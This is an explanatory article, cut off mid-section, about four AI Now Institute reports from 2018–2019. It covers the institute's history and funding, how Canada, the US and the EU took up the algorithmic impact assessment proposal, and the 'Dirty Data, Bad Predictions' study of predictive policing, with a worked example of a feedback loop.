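# Four AI Now Institute reports of 2018 and 2019: impact assessments, predictive policing, the AI workforce and disability

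## Who wrote these four reports, and what was the AI Now Institute?

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organization in New York that studies the social consequences of artificial intelligence. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, the head of a research group at Google, founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017, and it has been independent since mid-2022. While it was at NYU, its researchers and their collaborators wrote four single-topic works that are still widely cited. The first, from April 2018, proposed how public agencies should vet the software they use in making decisions. The other three, published in 2019, were a law review article on the police records used to forecast crime, a review of research on gender and race in the AI workforce (April), and a workshop report on disability (November).

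An automated decision system is software, together with its data and the people who use it, that makes or informs decisions about people or places. The definition includes the users because judges and police officers influence what goes into a risk score and then interpret the result, as Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Bias is systematic error or disadvantage that falls on some groups more than others, whether it comes from data, design or use. Predictive policing is the use of data to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will be involved in it, as offender or victim (person-based).

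### The institute at NYU and after

AI Now began as a symposium that Crawford and Whittaker led with the White House in 2016. According to Wikipedia's *AI Now Institute*, the institute launched publicly at a second symposium in November 2017. Funders had already committed money by then. In July 2017, Data & Society (2017), a research organization in the same field, listed AI Now among nine recipients of support from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The MacArthur Foundation supported the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017), which came out shortly before the launch.

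NYU celebrated the launch on November 15, 2017. Both founders had just joined the faculty of NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school. According to the school's notice, *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, six parts of NYU backed the institute: engineering, business, law, data science, education and the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was an outside partner. The advisory board included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a former Obama administration deputy chief technology officer and the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. By May 2019, NYU Law also listed the Partnership on AI, an association that large technology companies had set up, as a partner of the institute.

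In a radio interview summarized on Wikipedia, Crawford said that hospitals, schools and courts were taking up AI, and that people were treating the results as a purely technical problem. AI Now would therefore treat them as social problems first and bring in sociologists, lawyers and historians. The four reports share this premise and place the source of trouble mostly outside the code, in how agencies buy software, how police forces behave, who gets hired and promoted, and what doctors and engineers take to be a normal body.

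By the end of 2018 the institute was still small but prolific. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018), the third of its yearly surveys of the field, had ten authors, all affiliated with AI Now. They described a program in four areas (bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, labor and automation, safety and critical infrastructure) and listed recent work that ranged from a study of lawsuits over government algorithms to a large map of the labor, data and raw materials behind an Amazon Echo speaker. More than 1,000 people had registered for that year's symposium. The report also called AI Now the first university research center focused specifically on AI's social significance. That claim depends on the word "specifically", because Cambridge already had its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which received money from the same fund in July 2017.

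The AI Now Institute says it left NYU to operate as an independent organization in mid-2022, but its account of itself doesn't explain the change. Shortly before, in November 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, had appointed Whittaker and two colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as advisers on AI. Kak's term there ended in 2022, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute did not immediately become a separate legal entity. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog that relies on pages from June 2024, described it as a project under the fiscal sponsorship of Aspiration, a technology nonprofit. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers a project's money. By November 2026, AI Now described itself as a 501(c)(3), the main American tax category for charities.

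### Four works of four kinds

The impact assessment report came first, on April 9, 2018. Reisman and colleagues (Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker) addressed this policy proposal to public agencies and the communities they serve, and modeled their scheme on environmental review. They argue from precedent and from cases in which agencies had bought systems without public knowledge. They report no trial of the scheme, so the fair questions are whether it would work and whether anyone adopted it.

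Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) published *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* in the *New York University Law Review Online*, making it the only one of the four to appear in a law journal and not as an institute report. They compared public records of unlawful policing with public records of forecasting systems. Such a comparison can establish that a police force had a forecasting system while it was policing unlawfully, but what happened inside the software is harder to establish this way.

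West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) published the workforce report, *Discriminating Systems*, in April 2019. They described it as a year-long pilot study and the first stage of a multi-year project. It is a literature review that draws on computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. Its main figures come from other sources, including company diversity reports and a magazine's count of research staff. West, Whittaker and Crawford connected these findings with their own argument about how workforces and biased systems relate, which can be stronger or weaker than the figures.

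AI Now announced the fourth work in a footnote to the same report. It had just held a one-day workshop on disability, on March 28, 2019, with the NYU Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft, and it published the result on November 20. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) set out to capture and expand on themes from the discussion. It offers concepts, examples and a list of open questions, but no new measurements. A workshop report is well suited to showing researchers something they have been overlooking, and the AI Now Institute presented this one that way, saying that work on AI bias had concentrated on race and gender and had given disability much less attention.

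### The authors, then and later

A few names recur. Crawford and Whittaker each co-wrote three of the four works, Schultz and West two each.

In 2019 Crawford was a Distinguished Research Professor at NYU and a principal researcher at Microsoft. She no longer holds the NYU post, but Wikipedia's *Kate Crawford*, in a copy from May 2026, still lists her as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and describes her as a former director of research at AI Now. According to InfluenceWatch, as of June 2024 she also had a position at the University of Southern California and was no longer active at AI Now.

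Whittaker founded and led Google's Open Research group while holding a research post at NYU. She left Google, later served as AI Now's faculty director, then went to the FTC, and by June 2024 was president of Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app. As of November 2026, the AI Now Institute lists her as chief advisor.

West has risen entirely within AI Now. Washington Square News (2019), NYU's student newspaper, described her as a postdoctoral researcher when the workforce report came out. She and Kak are now the institute's co-executive directors, and she testified to the Senate Banking Committee in that role (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

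Two lawyers, Rashida Richardson and Schultz, supplied the legal expertise. Richardson was AI Now's policy director in May 2019, when NYU Law profiled the partnership, and Schultz was a professor of clinical law at NYU who also held an AI Now affiliation. The published record from the period contains little about Reisman, the first-named author of the impact assessment report. That report lists no author affiliations, and Reisman was not among the ten people who signed the annual survey eight months later. None of the three appears on the institute's team list of November 2026.

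The disability report drew its authors from a wider range of institutions. Only four of the eleven, Whittaker, West, Liz Kaziunas and Joy Rankin, gave AI Now as their affiliation. Mara Mills, Emily Rogers and Marcel Salas were elsewhere at NYU, Meryl Alper at Northeastern University, Cynthia Bennett at the University of Washington, Sara Hendren at Olin College and Meredith Ringel Morris at Microsoft Research. Morris helped organize the workshop, which Hendren and Mills opened by explaining the concepts from disability studies that the report relies on.

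### Company ties and funding

The title page of the workforce report lists Whittaker at "Google Open Research" and Crawford at "Microsoft Research", alongside AI Now and NYU. So two of its three authors worked for companies whose hiring and workplace culture they were criticizing. There is little sign that this conflict of interest softened the text. West and colleagues include Google and Microsoft among their examples of poor representation on the first page of findings, and open the introduction with protests by employees of both firms, including the walkout of 20,000 Google workers in November 2018.

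If anything, Whittaker's tie to Google would have made her more critical of the company. She had helped organize protests there over its handling of sexual harassment, so she was a party to some of what the workforce report describes. Within about a week of the report's release, she and a colleague published a letter alleging retaliation. According to Fortune (2019), Whittaker wrote that Google had told her that her role would change dramatically, and that to stay she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics, both at the company and at AI Now. Google denied any retaliation. VentureBeat discussed the dispute alongside the workforce report and asked what protection people have when they speak up about AI ethics from inside a company. The letter gives only one side of the dispute and does not establish that the report provoked Google. The disability report, published that November, lists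 AI Now as Whittaker's only affiliation on its title page.

After Google ousted Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, Whittaker predicted a clearer split between research at places like AI Now and research inside technology companies. The institute, which reproduces her remarks, has since adopted that separation itself and now refuses corporate donations.

AI Now accepted company money in the past. InfluenceWatch lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among its former funders. The InfluenceWatch profile has errors (it puts the founding of AI Now in 2007), but its list of funders is more credible than the rest because it cites the institute's own page. The list gives no dates or amounts, so it is unclear whether company money paid for any of the four reports. The disability report, by Whittaker and colleagues, has the closest corporate involvement on record. Microsoft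 co-hosted the workshop, employed one of the authors, and catalogs the report among its own technical reports.

Foundations have also funded AI Now. In August 2019, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for two years of AI Now's policy research on rights and liberties, which could have paid for only the last of the four reports. More recently, the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists a $500,000 grant to the institute.

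Published criticism of AI Now's backers is more about this philanthropic money than about Google or Microsoft. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet whose reporting InfluenceWatch relays, placed the institute in a network around the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar that it said had used its influence to get people into Biden-era regulatory agencies. The FTC appointments did happen, but the complaint is about what AI Now's staff did from 2021 on, and does not address the evidence in the 2018 and 2019 reports. AI Now says in general terms that its funders, past or present, do not dictate its findings, and that its current grants are generally not tied to particular projects. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but they can check the arguments and sources in each report.

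### How to tell influence from resemblance

Governments, police forces and companies have since done several things that the four reports recommended, but not necessarily because of the reports. "Documented influence" means that a policy text or a decision-maker names the report as a source or a reason. A "similar measure" is a later policy that resembles a report's proposal, with no document linking the two.

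Two events that came before the report show why the distinction is needed. In 2016, Santa Clara County in California passed a law requiring its elected supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it. In March 2018, the mayor's office in New Orleans decided to let a contract with the data company Palantir lapse, after journalists revealed that the city's police had been using its forecasting tool out of public view. Reisman and colleagues discuss both cases. If either had happened shortly after their report, an admirer could easily have credited them with it.

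Reisman and colleagues took the idea of an impact assessment for algorithms from the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have to write. They also acknowledged the data protection assessments in European law and an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for "algorithmic impact statements" in policing. A legislator who requires an impact assessment for AI may have got the idea from any of these earlier sources rather than from their report.

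Personal connections are weak evidence of a report's influence. The FTC hired three AI Now staff members, two of whom had co-written works discussed here, but a regulator can hire an author without adopting anything from the author's report. Lobbying doesn't establish influence either. In November 2018, Richardson, Schultz and two colleagues from NYU's law school sent comments to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing about a tool for predicting reoffending. According to NYU Law, they proposed that the state use impact assessments to evaluate the tool. The comments show that the idea reached a public body, but documented influence would require the commission to cite the idea in its own papers, or one of its members to say that it had influenced the commission.

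The test is cautious and will class some real influence as mere similarity, because officials often borrow without acknowledgment. Calling something a similar measure therefore leaves open whether there was influence.

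## What did the report on algorithmic impact assessments propose, and have governments adopted it?

An algorithmic impact assessment is a review of an automated decision system's likely effects. A government agency publishes it before adopting the system and repeats it while using the system. Reisman and colleagues proposed it in 2018 because few American agencies had to disclose anything about such systems, so the public had to rely on journalists, researchers and records requests. Canada, the United States and the European Union have since written some kind of impact assessment into their rules for public bodies. They have mostly kept the agency's self-assessment and dropped or weakened the parts that would have let outsiders comment, investigate and object.

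### The process, step by step

Reisman and colleagues modeled their proposal on environmental impact statements. They conceded that these statements had not solved environmental degradation, but credited them with informing the public and making agencies more sensitive to environmental values. A federal agency writes its statement before it goes ahead with a project. Similarly, an agency buying software would complete its first assessment before signing a contract, while officials and the public could still refuse the system. Agencies would also have to assess systems they acquired without buying them, such as a drone that Seattle's police had obtained through a federal grant.

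The agency first makes four disclosures, in a fixed order. It publishes its own definition of an automated decision system. It lists the systems it has or wants, with the purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable of each. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will address them. Finally, it sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running, for example within six months. The public then comments. Anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body, or go to court if the agency will not fix the problem. The agency repeats the process on a schedule, for example every two years, with a shorter update if little has changed.

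The report discusses the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, software that many school systems used to evaluate teachers. If a school district wanted to buy it, the district would first define which systems need assessment, using wording that Reisman and colleagues suggest, to include tools "used to measure or evaluate an individual teacher's performance". It would then announce that it was considering the software, which teachers would be scored, and whether the scores would count toward pay or dismissal. For the self-assessment, the district would talk to teachers, check whether the scores are unfair to those with small classes or many struggling pupils, and explain how a teacher could appeal. It would also promise researchers a record of past scores. A teachers' union could object during the comment period that nobody can recalculate a score, and could challenge the district if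 it bought the software without answering. Two years later, the district would have to repeat the process, with actual scores to examine.

In principle, an impact assessment lets people dispute an algorithm before anyone has lost a job because of it. Houston's teachers had to sue over their evaluations instead, and by 2017 their case was in federal court.

Unlike the report's proposal, the data protection assessments in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, bind companies as well as public bodies. But organizations need not publish them, and the law gives outside researchers no role in reviewing them. Andrew Selbst's proposal, made the year before the report, was closer because it included public comment, but it covered only predictive policing. Reisman and colleagues extended the idea to every kind of public agency.

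### Difficulties the authors foresaw

The first difficulty is defining which systems need an assessment. A definition that covers any automation used in making a decision would include the spell-checker an official runs on notes from an important meeting, which doesn't need an impact assessment. But a definition narrow enough to exclude the spell-checker may also exclude software that assigns children to schools. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers only the evaluation of individuals, so it would miss policing tools that forecast crime by place. Reisman and colleagues left each agency to write its own definition and relied on public comment to catch bad ones. This is a weak point because an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny gets to write the definition that determines which of its systems are assessed.

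*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* is firmer on trade secrets. It says a vendor may have a legitimate secret in its code, but is unlikely to have one in the fact that a system exists, why the agency bought it or what the agency's assessment found. It proposes that contracts require vendors to waive any claim to secrecy over testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups.

They also distinguished two kinds of harm. In a harm of allocation, a system denies some people a resource or an opportunity, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a zip code. In a harm of representation, a system reinforces the low standing of a group, as when Google's photo service labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Agencies find the second kind hard to predict, and environmental reviews can also miss harms. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an assessment failed to foresee that a new highway would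 further segregate a historically Black neighborhood, and residents won a multimillion-dollar settlement.

Reisman and colleagues worried that outside auditing would become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities, and that auditors on the agency's payroll might come to share its interests. Legislators could pay outside auditors or set up an independent body like an inspector general's office. The report doesn't estimate the cost of any of this, so it is hard to judge whether a small city could afford the full process.

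### New York and Canada

New York City was the obvious place to try the proposal. In December 2017, four months before the report, the city council had voted to create a task force on automated decision systems, and Whittaker became a member. The task force was to recommend how people could get an explanation of a decision, how the city could detect unequal effects and what it should publish. It never received a full list of the systems agencies were using. Its November 2019 report recommended a central office to guide agencies, which the mayor set up. AI Now responded within weeks with a "shadow report". Since 2022, a city law has required agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. New York therefore has something like the second of the four disclosures, but not the public process that was supposed to follow.

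Canada went much further. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, publish the result and follow rules that depend on the score. It applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended it in 2023 to decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring.

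The assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as of October 2025 it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages that risk, worth up to 75. The risk score, expressed as a percentage, determines which of four levels the system falls into, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for managing risk deducts 15 percent from its risk score.

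The deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent without the deduction and 48 percent with it. Under the directive's 2023 text, Level III requires a human to make the final decision and normally two expert reviewers, while Level II allows the system to decide alone and requires only one reviewer. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 mitigation points, so a department could earn the whole deduction with no points for consultation. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so an unknown risk is scored as low.

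Canada's version involves the public later and less than the 2018 proposal would have. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, but they have to publish only the second version, when the system already exists. There is no public comment period. The government keeps the right to let outsiders audit proprietary software, but researchers cannot demand access. People can appeal a decision about themselves where an appeal exists, but the directive gives them no way to challenge the assessment. But Canada also added requirements that Reisman and colleagues had not specified, including human decision-makers for high-impact systems and expert reviews with published findings.

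Departments were slow to comply. In 2021, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that only one assessment had been published, from the Treasury Board itself. By April 2024 there were 18, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The government replied that many of the hundreds of federal AI uses do not affect people or businesses directly and so fall outside the directive. That is a reasonable answer for software that monitors nature, but it leaves departments to judge which of their systems the directive covers.

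The directive is still in force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as mandatory for federal institutions, with a human making the final decision at the two highest levels. Canada has not passed a general AI law. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), the main attempt lapsed before the 2025 election, and a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, apart from some duties on automated decisions.

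### American and European rules

Democrats in Congress introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none has become law. The bills would require impact assessments from large companies rather than public agencies, and the FTC would enforce the requirement. The 2019 bill would have let each company decide whether to publish the results.

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, issued a memorandum requiring them to assess AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept the assessment requirement for a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

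Federal agencies must answer questions about impact assessments and appeals only for AI uses they class as high-impact, and they have made that choice inconsistently or in their own favor. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched entries for the same systems across years. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were outside the high-impact category a year later, so the questions no longer applied to them. Twenty-eight of the 44 went straight to "not high-impact", a change agencies don't have to explain, and 18 of those entries gave no explanation. The Justice Department used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its entries in an intermediate category. Two of its offices listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, in 2025, and only one classed it as high-impact.

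Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain, and then notify a regulator. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have made them involve representatives of affected groups and allow six weeks for responses, but the final law only encourages this. Chiara and Galli compare the assessment with those in the GDPR and the EU's law on online platforms, and say all three raise questions about stakeholder involvement, outside controls and publication.

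The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 27, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, the duty would have been in effect for only four months by December 2026.

| Element of the 2018 proposal | Canada's directive | US federal guidance (2025) | EU AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before acquisition | Before launch | Before high-impact use | Before first use |
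| Public list of systems | Separate register since 2025 | Yearly inventory | EU database for public bodies, with exceptions |
| Self-assessment | Published questionnaire | Yes, but the inventory gives only an outline | Goes to the regulator; public bodies file a summary in the database |
| Access for outside researchers | At the government's discretion | No right of access | No right of access |
| Public comment | No comment period | Feedback where appropriate, no comment period | Optional consultation |
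| Right to challenge | The individual decision only | The individual decision only | Complaint to a regulator |
| Renewal | On a schedule and after changes | Periodic | When circumstances change |

### Did the report cause any of this?

Canada is the strongest candidate for a government influenced by the AI Now report, but the documents do not confirm the influence. In 2018 Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer working on the policy, described the planned questionnaire to AI researchers in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. The paper uses the same name for the tool as the AI Now report and lists very similar aims, including to "increase capacity to evaluate" automated decision systems and to allow public consultation and external review, but it does not mention AI Now. An account from Université Laval in Quebec dates the Canadian assessment to March 2018, a month before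 the AI Now report. The order of publication therefore isn't evidence of influence, though borrowing remains possible because AI Now had outlined its idea online in February.

Canada's directive is a similar measure by the test set out earlier, though the overlap in wording makes some influence likely. The American and European rules are also similar measures, but there is less reason to suspect a direct link. In New York, AI Now took part in the process, but the law came first and the city did not adopt the framework.

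Scholars credit the report. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, from 2021, cites Selbst and Reisman and colleagues for the idea and calls Canada's version "checklist-style". Legislators may have found Canada's version a more useful model than the report. At an event of the Institute for the Future of Work, the British peer Tim Clement-Jones said he had based his own bill on the Canadian directive. If Canadian officials did borrow from AI Now, Clement-Jones got the idea indirectly, after the comment period had been dropped.

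### Objections, and how completed assessments have worked

The most common complaint about self-assessment is that it becomes a box-ticking exercise. Reisman and colleagues expected this, and compared it to workplace training on sexual harassment that employers complete and forget. As a remedy, they proposed a right to challenge poor assessments, but governments largely removed that right.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues found that in the American inventories, agencies had left the description of potential impacts blank for 45 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025. Nearly all of these systems were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A tool for screening résumés was already in use although, according to its entry, its impacts would be identified in a later assessment. These are failures of reporting, and the public cannot tell whether an agency did careful work that it did not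 publish.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raised a deeper objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They argued that institutions construct impacts as measures they can handle, rather than simply finding them, and that these measures may be far from the harms people experience. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, written by several of the same researchers and published the same year, broke assessments into ten components, including who assesses, who can see the results and what redress follows, and described how each can fail.

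One completed Canadian assessment partly supports this. Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with an automated system that can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's published assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, and many supporting documents were not public. On Reddit, applicants were trying to work out how much money in the bank was enough and how long they would wait, including one who wanted her parents to be there when her baby was born.

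The comparison is limited because Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, officers make all the refusals, and it does not show that the software lengthened anyone's wait. It does show that the questionnaire captures little of what applicants care about. The expert review was more informative, since it identified the model as a decision tree and explained how the department had trained and tested it. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

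Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum for *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) that Canada's algorithmic impact assessments improved once lawyers and subject experts joined IT staff in completing them. The government has also disclosed more about its use of AI, through a register that listed 409 systems in November 2025. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that the entries rarely explain how staff use their judgment or what training they get, and concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

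Christian Sandvig, who studies how to audit algorithms, raised a different problem in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He said an assessment can only deal with foreseeable harms, and he feared that many harms were unforeseeable. The 2018 framework partly addresses this, because it calls for assessments to be renewed and for researchers to monitor systems after launch. Canada kept the renewals but not the researchers, so the renewals depend on departments noticing their own mistakes.

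Selbst argued that assessments rely on the good faith and expertise of the organizations that carry them out, whose habits and fear of liability will shape what they write down. He still thought assessments were worth requiring, because even poor ones can teach regulators how organizations make these decisions.

AI Now grew more skeptical of the whole approach. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, from April 2023, the institute argued that audits tend to treat harm as a technical fault to measure and repair, that they put much of the work on people with few resources, and that they can entrench the companies they examine. It preferred rules that restrict harmful systems outright. The criticism partly applies to the institute's own 2018 proposal, which included outside auditing as one of its four disclosures. But that proposal also let the public try to stop a system before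 an agency bought it, and no government discussed here has adopted that part.

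## Did predictive policing systems learn from unlawful policing, and what changed after the study?

A forecasting system in Chicago used arrest records from years when, according to federal investigators, the city's police were acting unlawfully. For most of the other places in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, the public record shows that a system could have used tainted records, but not how those records affected its forecasts. Several cities have since dropped or banned predictive policing, and the EU has banned one form of it. There is little evidence that the article caused any of these changes.

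### Thirteen jurisdictions

Richardson and colleagues looked for places where the development or use of predictive policing overlapped in time with official findings that the police had acted corruptly, illegally or with racial bias. They found thirteen, including New York, Chicago and Ferguson, Missouri. For each, they compared the dates of the misconduct with public information about the forecasting system, including local government records, marketing material and news reports, and asked whether police data from the years of misconduct was available to the system.

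Many of the findings came from consent decrees and the investigations behind them. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement. Typically the Department of Justice investigates a police force, publishes its findings and negotiates reforms, which a judge or an independent monitor enforces. The force does not admit guilt, but Richardson and colleagues treat the findings as substantiated, which is reasonable given how much internal material investigators see. New Orleans shows why a court gets involved. A first federal investigation there ended in 2004 without a decree because the police had promised to reform themselves. A second, begun in 2010, found excessive force, unlawful stops and discrimination.

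In nine of the thirteen places, tainted data was available to a forecasting system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive. The article is inconsistent about which four these are. Its appendix marks Maricopa County, Arizona, as unclear, along with Baltimore, Ferguson and Milwaukee, but its main text presents Maricopa as one of the nine.

The nine cases also vary in strength. Philadelphia is a close fit because the misconduct was unlawful stops, and a later finding of biased practices covered months in 2017 when the police were already using forecasting software. In Miami the misconduct was officers' use of firearms, which would not obviously distort a record of car thefts. For Suffolk County, New York, the evidence that a forecasting system existed came from media reports, and the vendor was unknown.

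In data mining, "dirty data" ordinarily means data that is missing, wrong or inconsistently recorded. Richardson and colleagues also apply the term to police records that corrupt, biased or unlawful policing has produced or distorted. This broader definition covers quite different problems. If an officer plants drugs on someone, the arrest record is false, and a clerk could in principle delete it. If officers search one neighborhood far more than others and find real drugs, each record is true, but together the records mislead about where people use drugs. If a precinct commander talks a victim out of filing a complaint, as retired officers in New York described, there is no record to correct. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. The department was using the forecasting company PredPol by the time these errors came to light,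 but nobody has established whether the errors reached PredPol.

### Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County

Chicago is the strongest case. Its Strategic Subject List scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter. The version the city released in 2017 covered 398,684 people. It used eight variables: age at latest arrest, times as a shooting victim, times as a victim of aggravated battery or assault, arrests for violence, arrests for weapons, arrests for narcotics, gang affiliation, and a "trend" in criminal activity that the police never explained. The dataset's official description, *Strategic Subject List*, calls it arrest data from August 2012 to July 2016. The federal investigation that found unconstitutional force and poor record-keeping in Chicago covered 2011 to 2016, which includes every year in the dataset.

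It is less clear how much the tainted arrests changed anyone's score. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis for the research group Upturn, calculated that age alone accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in scores. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated that each decade of age lowered a score by about 40 points, that having been the victim of a shooting or assault counted for much more than an arrest for weapons or drugs, and that gang affiliation barely mattered.

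Biased arrests probably had more effect on who got a score in the first place. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone with at least one arrest in the previous four years received a score, whether or not they had any history of violence, while a gunshot victim with no arrest received none. A young man arrested without good reason would therefore get a score, and his age would raise it.

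One of the article's figures about Chicago is probably wrong. Richardson and colleagues write that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, and that almost 70 percent of this group had high scores. They credit Upturn and The New York Times, but Posadas counted 126,904 people, or 32 percent, which is slightly less than a third, and the Times analysis does not contain the figure. The larger problem is that the Chicago Office of Inspector General says everyone with a score had been arrested. This fits the list's variables better, because they include "age at latest arrest", which a person with no arrest does not have. The released file may have left out some kinds of arrest.

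The article also reports an evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, but describes its result in two ways. In one place it reports that being on the list had a direct effect on arrests, and in another that increased police contact had no direct effect on arrest. The evaluation itself, *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), resolves the difference. It compared 426 people whom the police put on the first version of the list in March 2013 with similar people who were not on it. The list did not reduce homicides in the city or make the people on it less likely to become victims. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but the numbers were tiny (nine people, against five in the matched group). Arrests in general did not rise significantly, and the extra contact with police did not explain the arrests for shootings. The Chicago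 police suggested that officers had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

The evaluation provides little evidence about dirty data. The 2013 version of the list ranked people by their past arrests alongside others who later became homicide victims, not by the eight variables in the 2017 release. The evaluation does show how police can create new records about people because they are already on a list.

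Palantir provided its software to New Orleans free of charge from 2012 to 2018. Slides by two city officials list the data that went into it, including calls for service, police reports and the cards officers fill out after stopping someone. Federal investigators had criticized the stop cards and arrest data in particular. They wrote that racial disparities in youth arrests in 2009 were too severe to reflect differences in crime alone.

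Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned these records before Palantir used them. They also note that the city described the people the system identified as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same group that the police had targeted. This is weaker evidence, because the people most involved in the city's killings could have had that profile regardless of how the police behaved. Richardson and colleagues accept that there may be other explanations.

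Maricopa County is the weakest of the three cases. In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office had been making unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. But the office had no known forecasting system of its own. Four cities in the county had used or tested one, and some of them shared data with the sheriff through a regional platform. Mesa, for example, had access to the platform and supplied crime data to PredPol, but nobody has confirmed that this data included the sheriff's records. "Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" reports no current evidence of dirty data in any of these systems. The case does show how one force's records could reach another force's software.

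### How a feedback loop works

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data or institutions that produce its next outputs. In policing, a department sends officers to a district based on a forecast, the officers record crimes there, and those records go into the next forecast.

In this illustration with invented numbers, districts A and B have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled A more in the past, so their files hold 60 records from A and 40 from B. The only patrol always goes to the district with more records and adds one record a day. After 100 days, A has 160 records and B still has 40. A's share of the records has risen from 60 to 80 percent, and the police now have what looks like good evidence that A is four times as dangerous as B.

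A real police force would not send every patrol to one place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who chooses between two districts at random, with each district's probability proportional to its share of the records. The table applies different rules to the same starting numbers.

| Where the patrol goes | A's records after 100 days | B's records after 100 days | A's share |
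|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| By lot, in proportion to records (average result) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| By the toss of a fair coin (average result) | 110 | 90 | 55% |

With the proportional lottery, the old imbalance persists but does not grow on average. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting records. If the records start at 60 and 40, about two-thirds of draws fall between 55 and 65 percent. A's share does not settle at 50 percent, even though the districts are equal. With the coin toss, it gradually approaches 50 percent, because where the patrol goes no longer depends on the records.

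Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the result much worse. If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and 11 percent in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second district.

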